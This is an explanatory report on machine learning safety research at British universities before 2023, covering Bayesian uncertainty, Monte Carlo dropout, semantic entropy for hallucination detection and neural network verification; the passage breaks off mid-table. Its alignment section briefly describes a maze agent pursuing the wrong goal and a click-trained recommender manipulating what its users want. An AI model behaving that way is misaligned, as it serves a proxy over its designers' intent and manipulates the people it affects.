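# Technical machine learning safety research at British universities before 2023

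## What is machine learning safety research, and who did it at British universities?

Machine learning safety research is the study of how AI systems that learn from data fail, and how to prevent those failures or catch them in time. Engineers supply examples, or a score to maximise, and a training procedure finds the rules the system follows, instead of a programmer writing them. Before 2023, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, University College London (UCL), Imperial College London and Edinburgh worked on the subject. Much of their work concerned ordinary systems of the time, such as image classifiers for cars, aircraft and medicine. A small part concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, or the more capable systems that might follow.

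### How the systems learn

Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define one as a stack of layers of simple units called neurons. Numbers enter at the first layer (for an image, the brightness of each pixel). Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the values from the layer before by its own weights, adds them up and adds a constant, the bias:

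$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_h w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}$$

Here $u_{k,l}$ is the total for neuron $l$ in layer $k$, and the $v$ terms are the values from the previous layer. The neuron then applies a simple function to the total. A popular one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero. In the survey's toy example, the inputs are 0 and 1, and the three neurons in the next layer have totals of 1, −2 and 1. After ReLU, they pass on 1, 0 and 1. The neuron with the largest total in the last layer gives the network's answer.

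Training sets the model's weights, which start out random, so its first answers are useless. A loss function measures how wrong each answer is, and calculus is used to work out which way to change each weight slightly to reduce the loss. The training program makes those small changes and repeats the process on more examples, often millions of times. The trained model can be very accurate, but the rule it follows is spread across all the weights, and no engineer chose it.

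Reinforcement learning is used for tasks where nobody can supply the right answer at each step. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines it in the usual way, as an agent changing its behaviour according to the rewards it collects while interacting with an environment. The agent receives no other instructions. The paper builds on the Deep Q-Network, a system from the London company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from only the screen images and the score. The network estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring, mostly plays the move with the highest estimate, and corrects the estimate when the reward arrives. When two such agents played a ball game together, competitive agents got better at scoring, while collaborative agents learned to keep the ball in play as long as possible.

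### Four research areas and the failures behind them

Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs change, by accident or because an attacker has changed them. The accidental kind often comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use: a car trained in California drives into snow. The deliberate kind uses adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. The Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, shows a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a change to one pixel. Researchers often state the property they want as local robustness. For an input $x$ and a small distance $d$,

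$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le d \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

so every input close enough to $x$ must get the same label. Formal verification tries to prove this for all such inputs at once, or else to produce a counterexample. Testing runs a large number of cases through the network, which is cheaper and proves nothing about the cases left out.

Research on uncertainty aims to make a model's stated confidence match how likely it is to be right. Suppose a network trained to tell dog breeds apart is given a photograph of a cat. Its output layer has one neuron per breed, and the network chooses the breed with the largest output, so it has to label the cat as some breed, such as a spaniel, possibly with a high score. That score does not capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little data and which more data would reduce. (A blurred photograph of a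 real spaniel is a different problem, since more training pictures will not sharpen it.) Bayesian methods, which appear often in work from Cambridge and Oxford, use a probability distribution over possible weights instead of one fixed setting. If plausible settings disagree about the cat, the disagreement is a sign that the label may be wrong.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs, or its internal workings, in terms people can understand. In the standard example, a bank's network rejects a loan application, and when the applicant asks why, the bank can only point to a very large number of multiplications. Huang and colleagues read European data protection law as giving that applicant a right to an explanation, though legal scholars dispute how far the right goes. Huang and colleagues also apply a standard from the car and aviation industries, where trust in a product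 depends on certifying it before sale and explaining any later malfunction, so a network that passes every test still falls short if nobody can investigate its accidents.

Alignment is the attempt to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The page *What is David Krueger working on?* briefly describes an often-told example of failure, in which researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the top right of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right. This is also a case of distribution shift, so alignment overlaps with robustness here. The agent could still navigate the maze well but went to the wrong place, and alignment researchers worry about the same combination in more capable systems.

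Alignment can also fail because of the score used in training. Designers can rarely measure what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. For example, a content recommender trained to get clicks can get more of them by changing what its users want. The Future of Life Institute's profile *David Krueger* lists this kind of manipulation among the problems the Cambridge researcher wants to control.

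### Three grades of relevance

The same mathematics can be used in a traffic-sign reader and a frontier model, so a paper's subject does not settle whether it mattered for the most capable AI. It helps more to know what the researchers were aiming at and how people later used the result, and papers can be sorted into three grades on that basis.

- Work aimed at highly capable AI, whether or not anyone has used it since.
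- Adjacent work that people later used to study, test or protect frontier models. Adjacent work is research on the reliability of ordinary machine learning systems, done for reasons that had nothing to do with advanced AI.
- Work with no known use on frontier models. A tool that proves things about a small aircraft network belongs here unless somebody has carried the method over.

Work in either of the top two grades counts as frontier-relevant. The scale has weaknesses. Good intentions are enough for the top grade, so a paper that nobody built on can rank above one that changed practice. And "no known use" depends on what AI companies publish about their methods, so the bottom grade probably includes some work that belongs higher.

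### How a British research group works

A research group usually consists of one lecturer or professor, their doctoral students, and some postdocs, who have doctorates and work on fixed-term contracts. Doctoral funding typically lasts three to four years, but the degree can take longer. Most postdocs are paid from a grant and work on the topic the grant covers.

Kwiatkowska's group is a good example. The University of Oxford listed nine doctoral students and four postdocs under her in about 2021. Three of the postdocs worked on FUN2MODEL, a project on automated reasoning about deep learning. According to the University of Oxford's *Projects* page, it ran on a five-year European Research Council grant of £2.4 million from October 2019. Yarin Gal led another group, OATML, in the same department. The university listed more than twenty doctoral students but only one postdoc there around the start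 of 2022. Their funding came from Rhodes, Clarendon and DeepMind scholarships, publicly funded centres for doctoral training, and industry. One student, Clare Lyle, was in both groups because Gal and Kwiatkowska supervised her jointly.

Postdocs do much of the daily work of running research groups. A University of Oxford advertisement for a post with Jakob Foerster, who works on reinforcement learning, lists duties such as developing algorithms, writing and maintaining the group's software, and helping to supervise students.

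### The main groups

Most of these groups came to safety from an older speciality. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page lists her students' thesis titles back to the 1990s, and for two decades they are about wireless protocols, medical devices and DNA nanotechnology. Min Wu, who started in 2015, wrote the first thesis on neural networks. According to Imperial College London, Alessio Lomuscio turned to machine learning in the same year, after a doctorate in logic and long work on software for checking multi-agent systems. His group, now the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, had already been studying how to prove that systems behave as intended, and it extended this work to machine learning. From 2018 to 2022 the American defence research agency DARPA funded the lab's work on verifying autonomous systems with learned parts.

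Cambridge started from statistics. Zoubin Ghahramani was a founding member of UCL's Gatsby Unit for computational neuroscience before he moved to Cambridge in 2006, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani* page, and the university describes Bayesian methods as a particular strength of its Machine Learning Group. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato spent three years there as Ghahramani's postdoc and, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *José Miguel Hernández-Lobato* page, returned as a lecturer in 2016. The Torr Vision Group at Oxford began in computer vision and now lists AI safety first among its applications, so its present description is a poor guide to what it did in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes Stefano Albrecht's group at Edinburgh as focused on coordination among agents, with the driverless-car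 company Five AI as a partner. The UCL DARK Lab studies agents in open-ended environments that lack reliable reward functions.

David Krueger's group at Cambridge is the clear exception. He states on his Computational and Biological Learning Lab page that his goal is to reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI.

| University | Group | Leader | Years | Subject before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
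| Oxford | OATML | Yarin Gal | Doctoral students from 2017 | Uncertainty and Bayesian deep learning; medicine, driving |
| Oxford | Kwiatkowska's group | Marta Kwiatkowska | Neural networks from 2015 | Formal verification, robustness |
| Oxford | Torr Vision Group | Philip Torr | Since 2005; at Oxford since 2013 | Computer vision, machine learning |
| Oxford | Visual Geometry Group | Andrew Zisserman, Andrea Vedaldi | Throughout the period | Computer vision |
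| Oxford | Foerster Lab (FLAIR) | Jakob Foerster | From autumn 2021 | Reinforcement learning with several agents |
| Cambridge | Machine Learning Group | Zoubin Ghahramani, Carl Rasmussen, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and others | Ghahramani from 2006 | Bayesian machine learning |
| Cambridge | Krueger's group | David Krueger | From 2021 | Alignment, generalisation in deep learning |
| UCL | UCL DARK Lab | Tim Rocktäschel | Doctoral students from 2020 | Reinforcement learning in open-ended environments |
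| Imperial | Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab | Alessio Lomuscio | Neural networks from 2015 | Formal verification |
| Imperial | Formal methods group | Francesco Belardinelli | Current students from 2022 | Safe reinforcement learning |
| Edinburgh | Autonomous Agents Research Group | Stefano Albrecht | Doctoral students from 2018; since moved to Singapore | Reinforcement learning with several agents; driving |

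Other researchers at these universities also matter, including Edinburgh's roboticists, Imperial's researchers on explanation and Cambridge's computer security group. Research groups varied a good deal in size. The University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page gives the size of Torr's group as 25 to 30 people at any one time, while Krueger had seven doctoral students at the time of his interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*.

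### What counts as university work

A paper counts as university work if its lead researcher worked or studied in a British university department. The source of funding does not matter, so a student on a DeepMind scholarship at Oxford is an Oxford researcher. The survey by Huang and colleagues qualifies because seven of its eight authors worked at Liverpool, Oxford, Lancaster or Queen's University Belfast. The eighth worked at a government defence laboratory.

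Three institutions need to be considered separately from ordinary university departments. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, employed many safety researchers in London, but it had a large company's computers and salaries, so its results are weak evidence of what a university department could do. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) were parts of their universities, but they existed to study threats to humanity's survival or future, and much of their work was philosophy and policy. Counting their output with everyone else's would make ordinary computer science and engineering departments look far more concerned with advanced AI than they were.

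People often crossed these lines. Zisserman held his Oxford chair and, according to Academic Influence's *Andrew Zisserman*, was affiliated with DeepMind as of 2014. Krueger worked in Cambridge's engineering department and was also a research affiliate of CSER, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). A paper still counts as the university's if its author had an affiliation like Krueger's. This report labels a paper "joint" if a department wrote it with DeepMind or one of the two centres.

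## How did Cambridge and Oxford teach neural networks to report uncertainty?

The Cambridge work grew out of Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to every prediction. A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a covariance function $k$, which sets how closely the values at two inputs should resemble each other, and then keeps only the functions that fit the measurements. After one exact measurement at $x$, the variance of the prediction at a new input $x^*$ is

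$$k(x^*,x^*) - \frac{k(x^*,x)^2}{k(x,x)}$$

A common choice is $k = e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. The variance is then 0 at the measured point, 0.63 one unit away and 0.98 two units away. A dog-breed classifier that behaved like this would report more uncertainty when shown a cat.

Carl Rasmussen of Cambridge and Christopher Williams of Edinburgh wrote the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). The main difficulty was using the method on large datasets, because the exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. Faster approximations exist, but in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues still found them hard to train on 37 million advertising records or on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

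Neural networks cope with datasets of that size, and the two kinds of model are related. In the 1990s Radford Neal and Williams showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights turns into a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. David MacKay and Neal also studied finite networks with a distribution over the weights, known as Bayesian neural networks. Training data $X, Y$ turn the initial distribution into a posterior, $p(W \mid X, Y)$, which gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights $W$. The prediction averages over all of them:

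$$p(y \mid x, X, Y) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid X, Y)\, dW$$

Nobody can calculate this integral for a network of useful size. Variational inference instead chooses a simpler distribution $q(W)$ and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The versions available by 2015 doubled the number of parameters and trained slowly, as Yarin Gal and his doctoral supervisor, Ghahramani, noted in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016, first posted in 2015). They argued that many engineers were already doing variational inference without knowing it.

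### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop a network from memorising its training examples. For each example, the training program sets a random selection of neurons to zero, so the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and scale the weights down to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani left it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
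2. Give it a new input and set a random selection of neurons to zero.
3. Record the output, then repeat with a fresh random selection, $T$ times in all.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty.

The method needs no change to the trained network, so it also worked on models that people had already built with dropout.

The theory treats each pass as a draw from $q$. If $M_i$ is the ordinary matrix of trained weights in layer $i$, the weights on a given pass are

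$$W_i = M_i \cdot \text{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

where each $z_{i,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and otherwise 0, which removes that neuron. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the usual dropout loss (average error plus a penalty on large weights) has the same form as the objective for fitting $q$ to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes that feed into one another. They concluded that a network of any depth, with dropout before every layer of weights, is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of that process. The result does not establish how good the approximation is, and most of the later objections concern exactly that.

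Their first experiment used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training data, a network with ordinary dropout predicted an absurd value with high confidence. The same network with Monte Carlo dropout was just as wrong, but its error bar was wider. The uncertainty kept growing away from the data in networks with ReLU neurons, but levelled off in those with tanh, another common type.

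To test classification, Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in 12 steps. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Over 100 passes through the network, the score for 5 on the middle images ranged across almost the whole scale, although a single pass could give a very high score. They suggested handing such cases to a person.

They also compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten standard datasets for predicting a number. One of these methods, probabilistic backpropagation, was by José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams. Dropout had the lowest or joint lowest average error on nine datasets, and on all ten it had the best log-likelihood, a score that penalises confident wrong predictions. Some margins were small. On Boston house prices, dropout's average error was 2.97 against 3.01 for probabilistic backpropagation, with standard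 errors of nearly 0.2 on each. Most of the networks had only 50 hidden neurons, so the comparison is weak evidence about large ones.

The last experiment used the uncertainty to guide exploration. A simulated agent chose each move from a single random pass through the network, so it tried options whose value was still uncertain. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent using the usual method of making occasional random moves took 175. The first agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still exploring, whereas the second had settled on its best moves.

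### What the spread measures

An average alone can hide the difference between a model that lacks data and a question that is hard to settle. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a shape by the road is a pedestrian, and an engineer runs it five times with dropout on. For a yes-or-no question, the standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy, in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

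The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability $p$ is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

| | Passes disagree | Passes agree |
|---|---|---|
| Five outputs | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
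| Entropies of the five outputs | 0.47, 0.72, 0.72, 0.47, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average of those entropies | 0.68 bits | 1 bit |
| Epistemic part | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |

The first column shows epistemic uncertainty, where plausible versions of the network give different answers and more training data could settle which is right. The second shows aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. In this case, the versions all agree that the picture is ambiguous, perhaps because it is blurred. Subtracting the epistemic part from the total uncertainty leaves the aleatoric part.

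The subtraction gives the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which helps researchers decide which examples are worth paying someone to label. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes a project on the shapes of galaxies in which astronomers used Monte Carlo dropout to pick the images with the highest mutual information. Picking by total entropy would have wasted effort on galaxies too blurred for anybody to classify.

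Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, measured both kinds in one network. They were then at Cambridge, and they opened with a fatal crash of May 2016 in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from 50 dropout passes. For the aleatoric kind, the network produced a second output for each pixel, a variance $\sigma^2$, alongside its prediction $\hat{y}$. In its simplest form the loss for a pixel is

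$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

The first term reduces the weight of an error when the network reports a large variance, and the second penalises large variances. If the error is 2, raising $\sigma^2$ from 1 to 4 cuts the loss from 2 to about 1.2. If the error is only 0.2, the same change raises the loss from 0.02 to about 0.7. The network therefore learns where it tends to be wrong without anyone labelling the difficult pixels.

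Adding both kinds of uncertainty improved accuracy slightly. On CamVid, a set of 367 training images of road scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 67.1% to 67.5%, and most of the gain came from the aleatoric part. The more useful result for safety came from varying the training data. The task was to estimate how far away each pixel was, and Make3D and NYUv2 are two separate image collections:

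| Training images | Tested on | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Epistemic variance fell as the training set grew and rose on scenes unlike the training data, while aleatoric variance barely changed. A car that monitored only aleatoric uncertainty would get no warning of such scenes.

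Speed was a serious obstacle. Gal and Ghahramani had pointed out that the passes could run in parallel, taking no longer than a single pass. Kendall and Gal did not have enough graphics memory to do this with a larger vision network, so 50 passes often took 50 times as long as one. One pass took 150 milliseconds, so a full estimate would take about 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels roughly 100 metres. Their claim that uncertainty estimates could have averted the 2016 crash therefore assumed a faster method than the one they had.

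### Is the spread really Bayesian?

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate. A true posterior gets narrower with more evidence. But if a single weight has trained value $m$ and dropout keeps it with probability $p$, its variance across passes is $m^2 p(1-p)$. With $m = 2$ and $p = 0.5$, the variance is 1, whether training used ten examples or ten million.

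Kendall and Gal measured falling variances, so the spread can shrink even with a fixed dropout rate, because training also changes the other weights. But their training set only grew fourfold, and Osband's point was that nothing guarantees the spread will shrink. Gal, Jiri Hron and Kendall replied in 2017 with Concrete Dropout, which learns the rate during training. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) explains that the method replaces the on-off choice for each neuron with a smooth approximation, so the training program can adjust the rate as it adjusts the weights. In the formula above, the variance disappears as $p$ approaches 1.

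Most users continued to set the dropout rate by hand. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, still presents it as a value the user chooses. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026), the researchers tried a range of rates, found that accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%, and chose 12.5%. This is a sensible way to choose an accurate classifier, but it doesn't ensure that the spread of its predictions correctly reflects its uncertainty.

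Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, a group led from Imperial, were worried about medical imaging, where dropout had become a default. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), they built a toy model with only ten weights, small enough to work out the exact posterior. Dropout can switch each weight on or off, so it allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of the model. The true model was not among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero, while simple bell-shaped approximations gave it a positive probability. Dropout also produces a posterior with many separate peaks even when the true one has a single peak, because switching weights off fixes where the peaks lie.

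This undermines the claim that dropout is a faithful approximation, but it is weaker evidence about whether the spread is useful as a warning. Any method that samples a finite number of networks leaves out the exact truth, including one that did better than dropout in practice.

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Ovadia and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, compared ensembles with dropout and other methods on images, text and advertising data. For the main image tests, they applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They measured calibration, meaning how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Under mild distortion, the methods were about equally well calibrated. Under stronger distortion, ensembles were more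 accurate and better calibrated than dropout. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not reproduce the benefit, so the extra size of an ensemble did not explain it.

An ensemble of ten requires training ten networks, although five gave most of the improvement. Dropout did better than a single ordinary network and usually better than temperature scaling, a simple correction that rescales confidence using held-out data. But when the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, most methods still confidently labelled the letters as digits.

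### Cheaper warnings, and a test in driving

In 2018, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, in Cambridge's engineering department, tried to get an ensemble's uncertainty estimates from one network. Their Prior Network outputs the parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution instead of a single set of class probabilities. The distribution describes how the probabilities predicted by an ensemble might be scattered. The average probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / \sum_k \alpha_k$, and a larger sum of the parameters means less scatter.

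With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give an average probability of 0.5. The first pair spreads the imagined ensemble evenly from 0 to 1, giving an epistemic part of about 0.28 bits. The second concentrates it around 0.5, leaving about 0.004 bits. One pass through the network can therefore distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. Malinin and Gales trained the network to give concentrated distributions on familiar data and flat ones on examples from outside the task. This method is limited because someone has to supply those outside examples, and the unfamiliar data a system receives in use may look quite different.

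Gal and his colleagues returned to driving more often than to any other application. In 2017 Rowan McAllister, Gal and others at Cambridge argued that a self-driving car's software works in stages, from perception to prediction to planning, and that each stage usually passes on only its best guess. An early mistake then reaches the planner with no sign that it might be wrong. They proposed that each stage also pass on its uncertainty, so that the planner could slow the car down. They had not built a vehicle to test this design.

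Gal's new group at Oxford, OATML, worked on practical applications. Angelos Filos, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble of models to imitate expert drivers in simulation, then tested it in scenes unlike the training data. Each model scored the possible routes. In the cautious version, the planner chose the route whose lowest score was highest, so one model's high score could not outweigh another's low one. If the scores differed too much, the system could request a human driver's input and learn from it. The method recovered from some of the shifts but not all. The team used an ensemble instead of dropout, in line with the findings of the Google comparison a year earlier.

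### Semantic entropy

Ensembles were impractical for large language models, which produce text one word or word-piece at a time, because few groups could afford to train even one such model. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), from OATML, addressed another problem with these models. When asked for the capital of France, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Entropy over the wording counts that split as uncertainty, even though both answers mean the same thing.

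Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $s$ to question $x$, then the probability of a meaning $c$ and the semantic entropy are

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 0.94 (using natural logarithms). Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers would have been merged and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

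A second, smaller language model is used to group the answers, and two answers go together if each is judged to imply the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and his co-authors checked 300 of these judgments by hand and found 92.7% correct on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The method needs no labelled examples or extra training.

Monte Carlo dropout captures epistemic uncertainty by changing the weights from pass to pass. Semantic entropy loses this ability because it keeps the weights fixed and varies only the random choice of words. Kuhn and colleagues left out mutual information because it is hard to estimate for very large models. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) therefore classes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

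The version that made the method widely known was *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they called confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model would sometimes name the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, even though only the random seed had changed.

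They tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, sampling ten answers per question. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity averaged 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. The researchers also broke 21 biographies written by GPT-4, a frontier model of the time, into 150 factual claims, and they detected the false ones better than two methods that asked the model directly.

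Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. For a question about when a television service launched, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledged a more basic limit, that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer ten times out of ten, all ten answers fall into one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero.

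### What later tests found

Later results have been less favourable. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) found in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* that individual detection scores, including semantic entropy, performed much better on some models and datasets than on others. They got steadier results by combining several scores.

A larger comparison came in June 2026. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four main models. Perplexity is the simplest of the rivals below, since it only asks how improbable the model found the words of its own answer. The figures are AUROC scores on question answering, as percentages:

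| Model | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | Classifier trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.0 | 71.2 | 65.8 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.7 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 74.0 |

Semantic entropy performed worse than perplexity on all four models, although it requires several answers and perplexity requires only one. On mathematics, it was barely better than guessing with the two Llama models.

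The test used five samples where the *Nature* study used ten, and its question-answering average included multiple-choice questions and questions that came with a passage to read. The Oxford researchers had removed such passages to make their questions harder. The third detector's result in the table is also puzzling, because it was trained to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, yet it beat semantic entropy on three of the four models. Perhaps entropy from five samples is noisy and the detector smooths some of the noise away. If so, the benchmark understates how well semantic entropy could work with more samples, which would take more computation.

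*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined repeated errors in long answers, where one false claim often leads to another. Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims immediately after it. On four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, even though they were almost four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). Once the text contains a false statement, the model tends to continue in agreement with it, so fresh samples also agree with one another.

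Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated errors that disappear when somebody rephrases the question from errors that persist through every rephrasing. They call the persistent kind "confabulation", almost the opposite of the word's meaning in the *Nature* paper. They tested 14 methods, including some related to semantic entropy that compare sampled answers, but not semantic entropy itself. Detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of persistent errors when the model had to answer. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", they missed 50%, with large differences between detectors.

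That second figure applies to a much smaller group of errors. When the model was allowed to say it didn't know, persistent errors fell from 36% of all wrong answers to 4%, because in most of those cases it now expressed doubt under at least one version of the question. The model asserted the remaining errors under every wording, even when it could have declined to answer. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that used the model's internal activity caught these errors best.

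## What could formal verification prove about a neural network?

Formal verification aims to prove that a network has a given property. Before 2023, British groups mostly tried to prove local robustness, meaning that no input within a set distance of a given one changes the network's answer. In a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, each of the 3,072 brightness values is usually allowed to change by a small amount, such as 1/255 of the full range. Even if each value can only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are $3^{3072}$ possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits, so nobody could test them all.

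Local robustness became the usual target partly because nobody could write down a better one. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) pointed out that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the real aim is to agree with a human observer. An engineer can specify that a lift must never open its doors between floors, but not which arrangements of pixels make a stop sign. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a picture whose label is already known and requiring the network to classify slightly altered versions the same way. Each proof therefore concerns a single picture and doesn't establish that the network's label is right, since a network that calls a stop sign a birdhouse under every small change is still locally robust.

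### The Oxford verifier of 2016

Huang, Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu built a tool called DLV, which turns verification into an exhaustive search for a counterexample. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. The user picks an image, a region around it and a set of small changes, such as raising or lowering certain values by a fixed step.
2. DLV applies the changes one after another, in every combination, until each chain of changes leaves the region. It checks the network's label at every point along the way.
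3. If the label never changes, DLV moves to the next layer. A logic solver called Z3 finds a region of neuron values there that covers the previous region, and a finer set of steps for searching it.
4. If the label does change, the solver works backwards to an input image that would produce those neuron values. Some combinations of values match no image, and DLV discards them.
5. If DLV reaches the output layer without finding a change, it reports that the network is safe at that image.

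A toy network shows why the later layers matter. Huang and colleagues trained it to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve, then checked a square region around one point. The search in the input layer tried the point and its eight neighbours on a coarse grid. All nine got the same label, so the network passed, even though the region also contained points with the other label. When DLV repeated the search on two neurons in the first hidden layer, it found one of those points.

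They then ran DLV on four image classifiers, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On handwritten digits, it could usually change the label by altering fewer than 100 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. When they limited it to 40 values, it could check the whole network and report some images safe. On German traffic signs, it took about 20 minutes to get a stop sign classified as a speed limit of 30, and seconds to get a limit of 80 classified as a limit of 30. The largest network, VGG16, was an ImageNet classifier from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group and had 138 million parameters (weights and biases).

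A theorem guarantees that DLV will find a counterexample if one exists, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The user must ensure that everything in the region looks the same to a human. The steps must also be small enough that the search cannot miss a change of label between two neighbouring points. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that computing such steps isn't practical. Pixels take whole-number values, so there is a smallest possible step, but checking every smallest step in a real image would take far too long. In practice DLV used a looser rule for the step size and searched only the values furthest from the layer's average.

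DLV reported one street sign "safe" on VGG16 after checking changes to 20,000 of the 3,211,264 values in the second layer, or about 0.6%. The search was thorough but covered only a small part of the neighbourhood, so I would not call the result a proof of local robustness for the image.

### Bounds and splitting

Most later verifiers calculate bounds instead of trying points one at a time. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and the output

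$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The task is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. (The formula is a roundabout way of writing the size of $x$ without its sign, so the true maximum is 1, but a verifier has to work that out.) The simplest method, interval arithmetic, takes the range of each neuron's input and works out the range of its output:

| Range of $x$ | Range of ReLU($x$) | Range of ReLU($-x$) | Upper bound on $y$ |
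|---|---|---|---|
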